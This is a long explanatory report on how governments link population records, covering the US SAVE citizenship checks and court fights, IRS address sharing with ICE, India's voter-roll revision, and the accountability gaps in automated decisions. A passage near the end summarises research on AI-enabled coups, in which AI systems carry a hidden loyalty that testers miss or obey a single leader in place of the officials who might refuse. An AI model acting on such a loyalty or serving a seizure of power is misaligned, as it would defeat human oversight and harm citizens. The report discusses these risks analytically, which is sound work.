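Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. An agency that wants to compare its benefit files with another agency's must sign a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority, and notify Congress and the public. Before it cuts anyone's benefit, it must check the mismatch independently, a step that Australia's Robodebt scheme skipped, and give the person a chance to respond. These rules cover benefits and federal payrolls but not voter rolls.

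A stricter law protects tax records. After Nixon's staff sought his opponents' tax returns, Congress in 1976 made returns confidential except where a statute allows disclosure. The law covers taxpayers' names and addresses, and it applies to everyone who files, whatever their immigration status.

### An order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agency heads to eliminate "information silos". He told them to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records, and demanded "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from state programmes that receive federal money, according to EPIC's *League of Women Voters v. DHS (Modified SAVE System)*, a case history by a privacy group that is suing over the result. His stated aim of stopping fraud and waste is a serious one. Congress's auditors estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government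 between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and offices that can't compare records will miss some of it.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so agencies still had to comply with the Privacy Act or find an exception. Five days later Trump signed a second order directing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give state election officials a way to check the citizenship of registered voters.

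### From benefit claims to voter rolls

The department already ran a suitable tool, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Congress had created it in 1986 so that benefit offices could check the immigration status of noncitizen applicants. For nearly four decades, it searched mainly the department's own immigration files, one person at a time, using an immigration number. It could not normally confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because the department had no files on them.

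In May 2025 DHS announced changes that connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let officials search by Social Security number. Officials could now also submit names in bulk, so a state could check its whole voter roll.

Grace Mensah, an invented example, came to Texas from Ghana, got a Social Security number as a permanent resident in 2009, and became a citizen in 2016. The check on her, as the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and the government's own filings describe it, runs as follows:

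1. Texas uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number.
2. DHS passes the details to the Social Security Administration, whose software compares them with its own files. It returns a true or false for each field, and a yes or no on whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead.
3. Grace's details match, but her file still describes her as a noncitizen. If Texas or Social Security holds her immigration number, SAVE searches 16 more government systems, where her naturalisation should appear.
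4. If those searches fail, an analyst looks by hand, sometimes in paper files.
5. If the analyst finds nothing either, SAVE prompts Texas to ask Grace for proof of citizenship.

SAVE is a database lookup, not an AI model that estimates how likely Grace is to be a citizen. Its errors come from old or missing entries, so a better algorithm would not remove them.

States that check their voter rolls also give DHS the lists. When a state supplies only part of a Social Security number, the Social Security Administration sends DHS the full number for DHS's own records.

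### Why the citizenship data goes stale

The Social Security Administration records people's citizenship when they apply for a number. It doesn't require them to report later changes, because a change may not affect their benefits. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a Virginia voter who tried and failed to correct their citizenship record before the November 2025 elections. The agency had warned that its citizenship data suited its own programmes but might be out of date for others, and the Department of Homeland Security had warned of "incomplete or false results".

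By September 2026 the updated system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,270, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). PolitiFact reported that Polk County, Florida, had confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens and removed them from the voter rolls, but could not say how many of the people flagged there had turned out to be citizens. Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the previous four years.

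Officials elsewhere counted the citizens among the flagged voters. In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, about a quarter had already proved their citizenship to the state. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half were citizens, according to The Texas Tribune. One man's registration form there bore the initials of an election worker who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) quotes a Texan named Nel, who had been voting for almost ten years when the state's notice came.

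The broadest estimate, from an examination published in December 2026, is that 22% of flagged people were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that share held for all 28,635 people flagged, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or one in every 10,000 voters checked. That is a low rate for a government database, but the errors fall mostly on naturalised citizens.

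The other 78% may have included citizens. Four naturalised Texans in the lawsuit received demands for proof. Two supplied it and stayed registered. The other two didn't and lost their registrations, and a county that counts only the people who reply would miss citizens like them.

Supporters think the tool is worth having despite the errors. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) covers a report that still judged the tool a valuable first screen. One supporter told The Washington Times (2026) that she was "pretty happy with that for a government program" and wanted the government to link tax data to it as well.

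### The government's case

In its *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, filed with the Supreme Court in September 2026, the Justice Department argued that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen. The system tells a state whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship, and the state decides what to do next. The department's standard agreement with states requires them to seek further proof and give the voter notice and a hearing, or whatever other process the law provides, before removing anyone. On this view, Texas harmed the four voters, and a state could have demanded proof from them without SAVE.

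The government also argued that the update improved SAVE, because the old system would have failed to confirm even more citizens, including nearly everyone born in the country. An American plaintiff who claims a privacy violation must show an injury of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised, such as the publication of a secret. The government said that moving a Social Security number from one federal office to another is not such an injury.

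The appeals judges answered the first argument by saying that states check voters in order to act on the results. Texas had already cancelled registrations, so it was predictable that other states would too. The government's emphasis on "only four voters" is also weak evidence of accuracy, because those four are members of the organisations that sued, and the county figures suggest many more errors.

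DHS has sometimes been less careful in public than it was in court. In July 2026 it released findings that, according to the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report*, identified 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" on Georgia's rolls. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reported that, according to the state's election office, most of them were applicants whose registrations were still pending.

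### What the courts decided

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued with EPIC and others in September 2025. DHS and the Social Security Administration did not publish the notices that the Privacy Act requires until the end of October, about five months after the new system started. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to halt the system that November because the plaintiffs hadn't shown irreparable harm, so states kept uploading their voter rolls while the case proceeded.

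On 22 June 2026, Sooknanan set the modified system aside in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She held that it broke the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens".

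Much of the appeal turns on how three statutes fit together:

- **The Social Security Act** makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtained or maintain them under a law passed since October 1990. Nobody disputes that this ban covers transfers between federal agencies. The government says it collects the numbers under an older law, so the ban doesn't apply.
- **A 1996 immigration law** requires the department to answer states that ask about anyone's citizenship. The government says it can't do so for people born in the country without Social Security data, and that the law applies "notwithstanding any other provision". The appeals judges saw little basis for reading a general duty to answer as silently cancelling a confidentiality rule. The government replied that they had ignored the subsections containing those words.
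- **The Privacy Act** lets people sue, but the government says it sharply limits when a court may order an agency to stop sharing records.

On 4 September the appeals court voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. The majority ruled partly on procedural grounds, because the government had raised its main argument about the Social Security Act only after losing. The dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, thought the system was probably lawful.

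The Supreme Court let the system resume on 25 September. In an unsigned order, the majority accepted that federal law bans states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but said that states could still make individual checks and that Sooknanan's ruling hindered them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026), she wrote that burdening "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government from not doing something it probably had no power to do.

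That order leaves open whether the system is legal. According to the docket in the Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the order lasts until the appeals court rules and the justices have dealt with any further appeal. The appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly but had not ruled by late 2026.

The effect on the November elections was probably small. Five weeks beforehand, Trump's campaign against noncitizen voters had not produced large purges, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). The 90-day ban has since lapsed, so states can again use bulk results to clean their rolls. DHS can also use SAVE for a newer project, compiling lists of all adult citizens in each state. A tool for answering questions about individual benefit applicants would then help produce something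 close to a national register of citizens. Congress has never voted to create such a register, whereas Estonia's government had to put its "superdatabase" plan to parliament.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, using a number that the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, find some of these immigrants. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people that summer, and in August the IRS sent about 47,000 of them.

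Tax confidentiality law lets the IRS give investigators some information for a criminal case unrelated to tax. The request must include the person's name and address, but ICE mostly wanted the IRS to supply the address, and the government read the requirement loosely. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the transfers were unlawful, and she later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times. The IRS admitted that in a few thousand cases it had sent details it should have withheld even under the government's loose reading.

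In February 2026 an appeals panel declined to block the sharing in a separate suit by immigrants' groups, but a later appeals ruling went against the government. A ruling against the government cannot undo an agency's past use of an address.

The transfers may also reduce federal tax revenue. The Budget Lab at Yale University estimated in 2025 that lower tax compliance by immigrants could reduce revenue by $313 billion over ten years, though the figure depends on how many are assumed to stop filing and so disappear from the records.

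### The data lake and the software that searches it

SAVE queries other agencies' databases, whereas a data lake stores copies of many databases in one place. The immigration service within DHS has had a data lake for years. EPIC says the department expanded it in 2025 to hold tax, medical and biometric records and children's case files, and alleges that it also draws on state voter databases. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but anyone can check its claim that the department has published no Privacy Act notice for the lake and last assessed its privacy risks in 2018. Without a notice, people don't know whom to ask for their records, and NATGRID leaves people in India in much the same position.

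AI plays a larger part in immigration enforcement than in SAVE. Much of the software comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. In April 2025 ICE gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to arrest and to track who has left the country.

In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on a user guide to ELITE, another Palantir tool. ELITE maps possible targets, opens a file on each person, and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees public health insurance for people on low incomes. Unlike SAVE's yes-or-no result, the score is an estimate, and a wrong estimate could send armed officers to a stranger's home.

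DHS's published inventory of its AI uses also lists a language model that ICE uses to summarise and translate tips from the public. A mistaken summary could move a false accusation up the queue, though staff can read the original.

The documentation on these tools doesn't show how accurate they are, and there appear to be no public figures on how often ELITE's addresses are wrong. It is also unclear whether any of the tools can search the data lake or the voter lists that states uploaded to SAVE.

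### What Congress could change

The Congress that voters elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, so it has no bills yet. The best indication of what it might consider is the Privacy Act Modernization Act, which Democratic senators introduced in March 2025 in response to the first wave of data sharing. The bill would narrow the exceptions to the 1974 act and strengthen people's right to sue. The government's lawyers had relied most on those exceptions and on the limits to that right. The bill lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

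Other members want the opposite. The House has passed bills requiring people to prove citizenship when they register to vote, which would give states more reason to use SAVE. A new privacy law would also need either the signature of Trump, who ordered the records joined, or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

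## How control of population records can entrench a government

The American citizenship checks show how quickly a government can put old records to a new use. To help the government stay in office, that use would have to weaken its rivals or win over voters in a way that the next election or court case couldn't easily undo. This might happen in five ways, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

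| Route | How it could keep a ruler in power | Records involved |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Police stop opponents before they organise | Identity, address, household, travel |
| Conditional benefits | People stay quiet to protect a rating, a job or a payment | Penalties, benefits, public payrolls |
| A loop with firms | Government data and contracts improve the surveillance tools that the government buys | So far, mostly police video |
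| Elections | A ruling party courts voters from benefit lists, or officials strike voters off the roll | Benefit lists, electoral rolls |
| Inheritance | A new ruler takes over a register that somebody else built | Population registers, payrolls, fingerprints |

### Stopping opponents before they organise

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) study what they call preventive repression, meaning anything a government does to identify and neutralise opponents before they can protest. They use game theory to work out what a government and its opponents each do when both try to anticipate the other.

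In their model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort, r, to put into prevention, and S(r) is the probability that it stops an opposition group from ever organising. The group chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising, and G(p) is the probability that it topples the government if nobody has stopped it first. So:

chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Effort is a burden for both protesters and the police, and better technology reduces that burden for both. For example, phones help protesters coordinate and help the police track them. Each side chooses how much effort to make without first seeing the other's choice.

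In this model, better technology always leads the government to repress more, because prevention becomes easier and the government expects a more active opposition. The opposition may do more or less, because organising becomes easier but is more likely to fail. The government's risk of losing power can therefore rise or fall.

Suppose new technology raises the chance that a government stops an opposition group early from 50% to 70%, and the chance that a surviving group wins from 20% to 30%. The government's risk of falling to any one group drops from 10% to 9%. Anyone who counted only the movements that reached the streets would wrongly conclude that the government had become weaker, because those movements win more often. If surviving groups won 40% of the time, the risk would instead rise to 12%.

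Unlike phones, population records such as tax files are available to the government but not to opposition groups. If technology lowers only the government's costs, the same model unambiguously predicts that the government will repress more, the opposition will do less, and the government will be less likely to fall. This prediction assumes that more repression always stops more opponents. The model leaves out wrongful arrests that turn families against the government, and poor data produces many such arrests.

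Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested on Chinese counties whether better surveillance leads to more arrests and less public spending. People who hate a dictatorship usually hide it. In theory, a ruler who can't tell who is dangerous has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with clinics and pensions, but if surveillance can identify the few likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper.

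The test used the Golden Shield, a police computing project. Its first phase, finished in 2005, built databases holding each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, and linked them to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system detects it through a database lookup, as the travel ban on debtors does, and alerts the local police, who stop the journey.

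About 40 prefectures, the tier of government above counties, finished this phase before about 280 others. Xu compared changes in spending between the two groups. Counties with the finished system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Their welfare and farm spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, and there was no clear difference in education spending.

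The figures on prisoners come from the project's second phase, which installed street cameras. For every ten counties, pilot counties held roughly one more political prisoner a year, compared with an average of 1.3. The gap had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most activists or because people had learned to hide.

Xu's evidence on population databases concerns budgets, which also pay for ordinary policing, while the evidence on arrests concerns cameras. Even so, this evidence is the closest anyone has come to measuring how a linked population register affects a government's choices, and the results fit the theory.

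Other scholars doubt that the technology matters this much. Minxin Pei, who wrote a book on China's surveillance state, told Cheung (2024) that control there owes more to the Communist Party's human organisation than to facial recognition or tracking. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people more obedient at first, but the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risks.

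### Ratings and lists that punish disloyalty

*Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2021) models how a state could use a published rating to get its critics' neighbours to avoid them, in which case it might not need to arrest anyone.

A government can discourage criticism by publishing one rating for each resident, "good" or "blacklisted", and giving a good rating only to people who both treat others fairly and don't criticise the government. For example, customers in a big city might use the rating to judge whether a plumber is honest. If he is blacklisted, they can't tell which test he failed. He keeps quiet because speaking out would make him look like a cheat. Tirole calls this bundling. In his model, a government chooses it only if it is autocratic enough to value obedience over its citizens' welfare.

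The scheme works best where people deal mainly with strangers, because customers who know a plumber personally will ignore the rating. The state must also suppress private ratings, since a company that rated only workmanship would expose the deception. The scheme fails if many people dissent, because blacklisting is then weak evidence of dishonesty. People must know how officials calculate the rating but not be able to see its separate parts.

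Tirole describes his paper as social science fiction and doesn't claim that such a system exists. Some of China's pilots came close. Rongcheng's, for example, counted petitions in the same total as traffic tickets and blood donations. But few city dwellers knew of these schemes, so hardly anyone's reputation could suffer.

Punishing opponents directly is cruder and has better evidence behind it. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in a program called Maisanta, a searchable list with no AI. Research that Xu cites found that the listed voters' earnings then fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

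Venezuela later tied food aid and cash bonuses to a state identity card, the *carnet de la patria*, but this didn't secure enough votes for Nicolás Maduro in the 2024 presidential election. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from polling stations showed him losing by about two to one. He stayed in office because the electoral authority declared him the winner and the security forces supported him.

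### Firms that learn from government data

China's purchases of facial recognition offer a test of whether governments and AI companies strengthen each other. Developers need huge numbers of faces to train facial recognition models.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether working for the police helps firms develop products they can sell elsewhere. It compares companies that won police contracts in places with many police cameras to companies that won them where cameras were scarce. Over three years, the first group released about two more commercial products than the second. Both groups had police contracts, so the money and connections that come with a contract are unlikely to explain the gap. The most likely explanation is access to the video.

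In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of local unrest with nearly three million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest, since the police buy most where they expect trouble. Some weather makes protests more likely, so the researchers checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that already had the software. A stock of software one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a large stock of both software and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, which makes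 it less likely that the result only reflects well-run cities having both more AI and less unrest.

Companies that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, around half of them commercial. They were three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers claim that AI contributes to China's political stability, not that it is the main reason for it.

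The training data in these studies was mostly police video, not tax or welfare files, so they can't show that providing a population register would have the same effect. They do suggest that a register matters for identifying people on camera. Software identifies a person in an image by comparing it with a file of identified faces, and a national identity database is the largest such file. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The need for such a file may be why cameras alone achieved so little. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that findings on surveillance and protest conflict partly because studies group visible cameras with systems that identify people.

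### Benefit lists in election campaigns

Ruling parties can also use government records to campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) reports that before Hungary's 2022 election, the governing party's messages reached people through contact details they had given the state for purposes such as Covid vaccination. In March 2024, India's IT ministry sent millions of people a WhatsApp message with a letter from Prime Minister Narendra Modi about his government's welfare schemes. The Election Commission ordered the ministry to stop. The ministry replied that it had sent the messages before the campaign rules took effect and that some had arrived late.

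Such lists give a ruling party an advantage that opposition parties can't match, though a limited one. The southern state of Andhra Pradesh went further than most states. Its government appointed about 260,000 volunteers, each responsible for some 50 households. They knew what benefits every family received and delivered pensions to the door. The Election Commission barred them from handing out payments before the 2024 election. In that election, the ruling party fell from 151 of the 175 seats in the state assembly to 11.

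People may also back a government because it has helped them, which is how democracy should work. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, studied a cash programme in Uruguay that used a formula to decide who qualified. They compared otherwise similar households just on either side of the cut-off and found that those who got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government, though nobody had threatened them. This differs from Maisanta if people would have kept the payment even if they had supported someone else, which a secret ballot makes much easier to guarantee.

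### India's voter-roll revision

Officials can affect an election more directly by deciding who is on the roll. In mid-2025 the Election Commission of India, which is constitutionally separate from the government, began a revision of the voter rolls that it calls a Special Intensive Revision. There was a real problem to fix, since old rolls still list people who have died or moved.

In West Bengal, the commission tried to link current voters to the state's 2002 roll, either directly or through a parent. Software then flagged "logical discrepancies", such as a mismatched parent's name or an age gap between parent and child of under 15 or over 50 years, according to Rediff's *SC directs public display of voter discrepancies in Bengal* (2026). The Straits Times (2026) reports that the Supreme Court criticised "opaque" AI software. From these descriptions, the software seems closer to record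 matching followed by written rules than to opaque AI.

According to The Reporters' Collective, the software flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, about one in six, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41% of the electorate. It also says the commission had not tested the software or written instructions for using it. America's SAVE system flagged about one voter in 2,270. One of the voters flagged in India was Md Firoz Uddin Ahmed, a teacher who had been voting since 2001. Article 14's *Ahead of West Bengal Polls, 2 Million Voters Are Excluded* (2026) reports that the 2002 roll had left out the "Md", short for Mohammad, that appears on his other official documents. The Straits Times interviewed a man named Faridul whom the roll listed as "Fa. Ridul".

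The courts intervened several times before the state election on 23 and 29 April 2026:

- **January.** The Supreme Court ordered officials to display the flagged names at village and block offices, so that people could see them and submit documents.
- **February.** It enlarged the pool of judicial officers after the head of the Calcutta High Court warned how much work it would take to verify about five million cases, Verdictum (2026) reports.
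- **6 April.** It refused to delay the final rolls for people who wanted to appeal. Anyone with a pending appeal could not vote.
- **13 April.** The judges remarked that they couldn't interfere with a result unless the winning margin was smaller than the number of excluded voters, according to Roy (2026), in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*.

A revision of West Bengal's electoral roll removed up to 9.1 million names, nearly 12% of the electorate, most of them as dead, absent or duplicate entries, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026). The total includes 2.71 million people whom judicial officers found not entitled to vote. The officers rejected 47% of the cases they decided and found the other three million or so people entitled. About 2.7 million people challenged their removal, but in April The Wire reported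 that only two of those excluded after adjudication were known to have had a tribunal hearing.

It is unclear whether the revision entrenched anyone. The party governing West Bengal opposed it and protested against the commission and the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs nationally. Civil society groups warned that the exclusions fell disproportionately on Muslims and other minorities, but nobody knows how the excluded people would have voted or how many were ineligible.

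The episode weakens the common argument that state databases are too inaccurate to be dangerous. The Reporters' Collective reported that the commission had told the Supreme Court its software for finding duplicate voters was ineffective. Bad records hamper police looking for one organiser, but an error on a voter roll is enough to stop someone voting, whether or not anybody intended it.

### Registers that outlast their builders

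Amsterdam's population register in 1941 is the usual example of the danger that someone else could take control of a government's records. Dutch municipalities had kept a card on each resident for ordinary administration, and it listed the resident's religion. Jacobus Lentz, head of the national inspectorate of population registers, had proposed a compulsory identity card, which the Dutch government rejected before the German invasion. The occupiers adopted it and added a "J" to the cards of Jews. About three-quarters of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France.

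The register was probably one of several causes. The historian Marnix Croes found that survival rates differed greatly between Dutch municipalities even though all kept similar files, so the zeal of the local police and the chances of finding a hiding place must have mattered too. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry and destroyed part of it. The Germans executed twelve of them.

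When the Taliban took over Afghanistan's ministries in August 2021, they gained records that the government they overthrew had collected on its own soldiers and police. An American-funded payroll system held about half a million of these records, with at least 40 items on each, according to a 2021 report by Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori in MIT Technology Review. The system existed largely to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who didn't exist. The files included the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for each recruit. A former commander later told Human Rights Watch that Taliban officials in Kandahar had taken his fingerprints and iris scans to check whether he had served.

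By mid-2023 the United Nations mission in Afghanistan had documented at least 218 killings of former officials and security force members. No one has established how many of the victims the Taliban found through databases, and in small towns neighbours could often point out a former soldier's house.

An election can also pass a system to a new government, with less dramatic results. Telangana's voters removed the party that had introduced Samagra Vedika, even though it controlled the software, and the next government used the same software to screen applications for food cards.

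### Officials who might refuse

In each of these cases, an official had to act on the records. During the West Bengal revision, local officers were supposed to consider every case before summoning a voter. Facing impossible deadlines and millions of flagged cases, they printed and signed the notices in bulk, according to The Reporters' Collective. Although the officers remained in their posts, their judgement no longer affected the outcome.

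Two groups of AI researchers worry that such officials will disappear. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that anyone seizing power illegally has needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants. AI systems that did those jobs would remove that obstacle if their makers built them to obey one leader, if someone hid a loyalty in them that testers missed, or if a small group kept the most capable systems for itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no conspiracy. States look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI supplied most of these, governments would have less reason to do so.

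Population data plays a small part in the first argument because a coup depends mostly on who controls the armed forces and communications in the first few days. The records would matter more afterwards, when the new rulers needed to find critics, pay supporters and keep public services running. Software could do that work without the old civil service only if the records were already digital and linked. The second argument depends on them even less, since a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would have less reason to record their incomes, though it might still want the records for control.

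The protection lost by removing officials depends on how often they would refuse orders. Lentz served the occupiers willingly, and most Dutch registry staff obeyed them. Some historians credit René Carmille, who ran France's wartime statistics service, with deliberately failing to tabulate the data on religion in its punch-card files, though others question how much he sabotaged the work. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau.

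Whole offices refuse to cooperate more often than individuals do, and usually for more ordinary reasons. Chinese tax offices and courts withheld their files from City Z because they answered to different superiors, so refusing took no courage. AI agents wouldn't remove this obstacle by themselves, since an agent can't read a database that another office has closed to it. A leader would first have to order the offices to open their files, as Trump did in March 2025, and the orders would have to hold up in court.

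## How accountability weakens, and what has restored it

When a leader signs an order to open government records, a court knows whose reasons to examine. Responsibility for an ordinary mistake about one person is harder to trace, because several offices and companies each contribute to the decision and nobody makes all of it.

### One wrong decision

In an invented example, a hospital porter named Martin Novak receives housing benefit. Another man with the same name and birth year works in a warehouse, which reports his wages without an identity number. As a result, the benefits agency stops the porter's payments.

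| Step | What happens | What those responsible can say |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The tax office files the warehouse's report as it arrived | The report is accurate |
| Sharing | The tax office sends the file to the benefits agency | The law allows it, and users should check what they receive |
| Matching | A contractor's software links the wages to the porter | The match scored above the threshold that the agency chose |
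| Scoring | A statistical model ranks his claim among the riskiest | Anyone with an undeclared second job should score high |
| Deciding | A caseworker with 60 files to clear that day stops the payments | The score was high, and he can appeal |
| Appeal | A tribunal restores the payments four months later | It can rule only on the claim in front of it |

Every answer in the right-hand column is reasonable. The wage report is true, so the tax office has nothing to correct. The tribunal's order doesn't reach the contractor's database, where the wrong link remains. Next month the warehouse reports its wages again, and the porter's claim returns to the top of the list.

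Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, calls the automated version a problem of "many layers", because an official who has to explain a decision can only point to what the system recommended.

### Proving a negative

To win his appeal, Novak has to show that he has never worked at the warehouse. People faced the same problem under Robodebt, which left them to find old payslips, and so did Bismillah Bee when Telangana's state government told her that her husband owned a car. The agency can rely on a database entry alone, and the claimant has to disprove it with documents that may not exist.

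Many people give up on challenging decisions, which also distorts what officials know about their own mistakes. In the example of one million claimants, a model wrongly flagged 49,500 of the 57,500 people on its list. Suppose the office stopped payments to everyone on the list, one in 20 of those wrongly flagged appealed, and half of those appeals succeeded. Officials would see about 1,240 successful appeals and could report that 98% of their decisions had stood, even though 86% were wrong.

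Even a successful appeal may not help other people in the same position. From 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt under the Robodebt scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal any of these rulings, though an appeal might have produced a public one. The government kept sending Robodebt letters to other people until 2019.

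Trade secrecy can make a challenge harder still. Reporters in Telangana could not get Samagra Vedika's code because of Posidex's commercial rights. Officials in Idaho also claimed trade secrecy after a statistical formula cut the care budgets of disabled adults. A federal judge made them disclose the formula, and the claimants' experts found that the state had built it on flawed data after discarding most of its records. In 2016 the judge ruled that the state had violated the claimants' right to due process. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the details to a regulator or judge, who weighs the claim against the affected person's right to an explanation.

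Security exemptions can remove checks on how the state uses its records. India exempts NATGRID, which links databases for its security agencies, from most information requests. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence work from its limits, according to Sania and colleagues. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera as a convenience that let passengers pay by face scan, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

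### Do officials overrule the software?

Governments often defend such systems by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The protection this offers depends on how often, and in which cases, the human overrules the system.

Some evidence on human review is discouraging. From 2014, Polish job centres scored unemployed people and sorted them into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the group but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to ministry figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Israel's army said that analysts verified each target suggested by Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza. But Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male.

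Other officials have done better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong, even though that could require a supervisor's approval. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

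The Pennsylvania staff had information of their own because they had spoken to the caller. A caseworker who sees only a score and a wage record has no other information to weigh against them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the formal presence of a human isn't enough for accountability. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency therefore can't pass all the responsibility to the lender.

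### Centralised and fragmented systems

Sania and colleagues followed six AI systems in six countries through ten stages, from each system's original proposal to its present state. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the type of government, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike. Their question was broader than data ownership, but the result suggests that dividing the data among many owners may not prevent the worst abuses.

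The most centralised systems were Sfera and a police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Few people inside the government could veto them, and outside checks were weak. Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras in the United States was the most fragmented, and it also escaped oversight. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities use the cameras, and each customer owns the data its cameras record. Customers can pass data informally to federal agencies and so get around state laws. Police must log a reason for each search, but investigators found many entries too vague for an auditor to use. The company can't detect misuse by its customers, and no single official can shut the network down.

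One fragmented network is thin evidence for a general rule. The study also looked only at features that make abuse easier and left those that restrain it for later work. Still, the comparison helps explain why Estonia's design has held up better than Flock's. Flock's network divides responsibility as well as data, while X-Road separates the databases but applies one set of security rules to all of them. In Estonia, a ministry could cut off the police when they failed to connect to the Data Tracker.

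Of the six systems, only Amsterdam's Smart Check has been formally shut down, after a series of bias audits. Outsiders also knew more about its model and training data than about those of the other five.

### Do digital administrations hide their failures?

Niu's title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but ministers and palace staff controlled which documents reached them. Niu suspects that digital administration works similarly, handling errors and complaints internally so that fewer become public.

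The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. It compares a United Nations index of online public services, scored from 0 to 1, with a database of AI failures compiled from press reports and other public sources. When a country's index rose by 0.1, the chance that the database included any failure there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. Among countries with at least one recorded failure, the index did not predict the number of failures per head.

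The result is fragile. It rests on 80 observations, and the main estimate misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method meets the threshold, but it relies on only the six countries that had failures in some years and none in others. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than they appear to. The database also includes failures of private companies' products, which a government could hardly conceal through its online forms.

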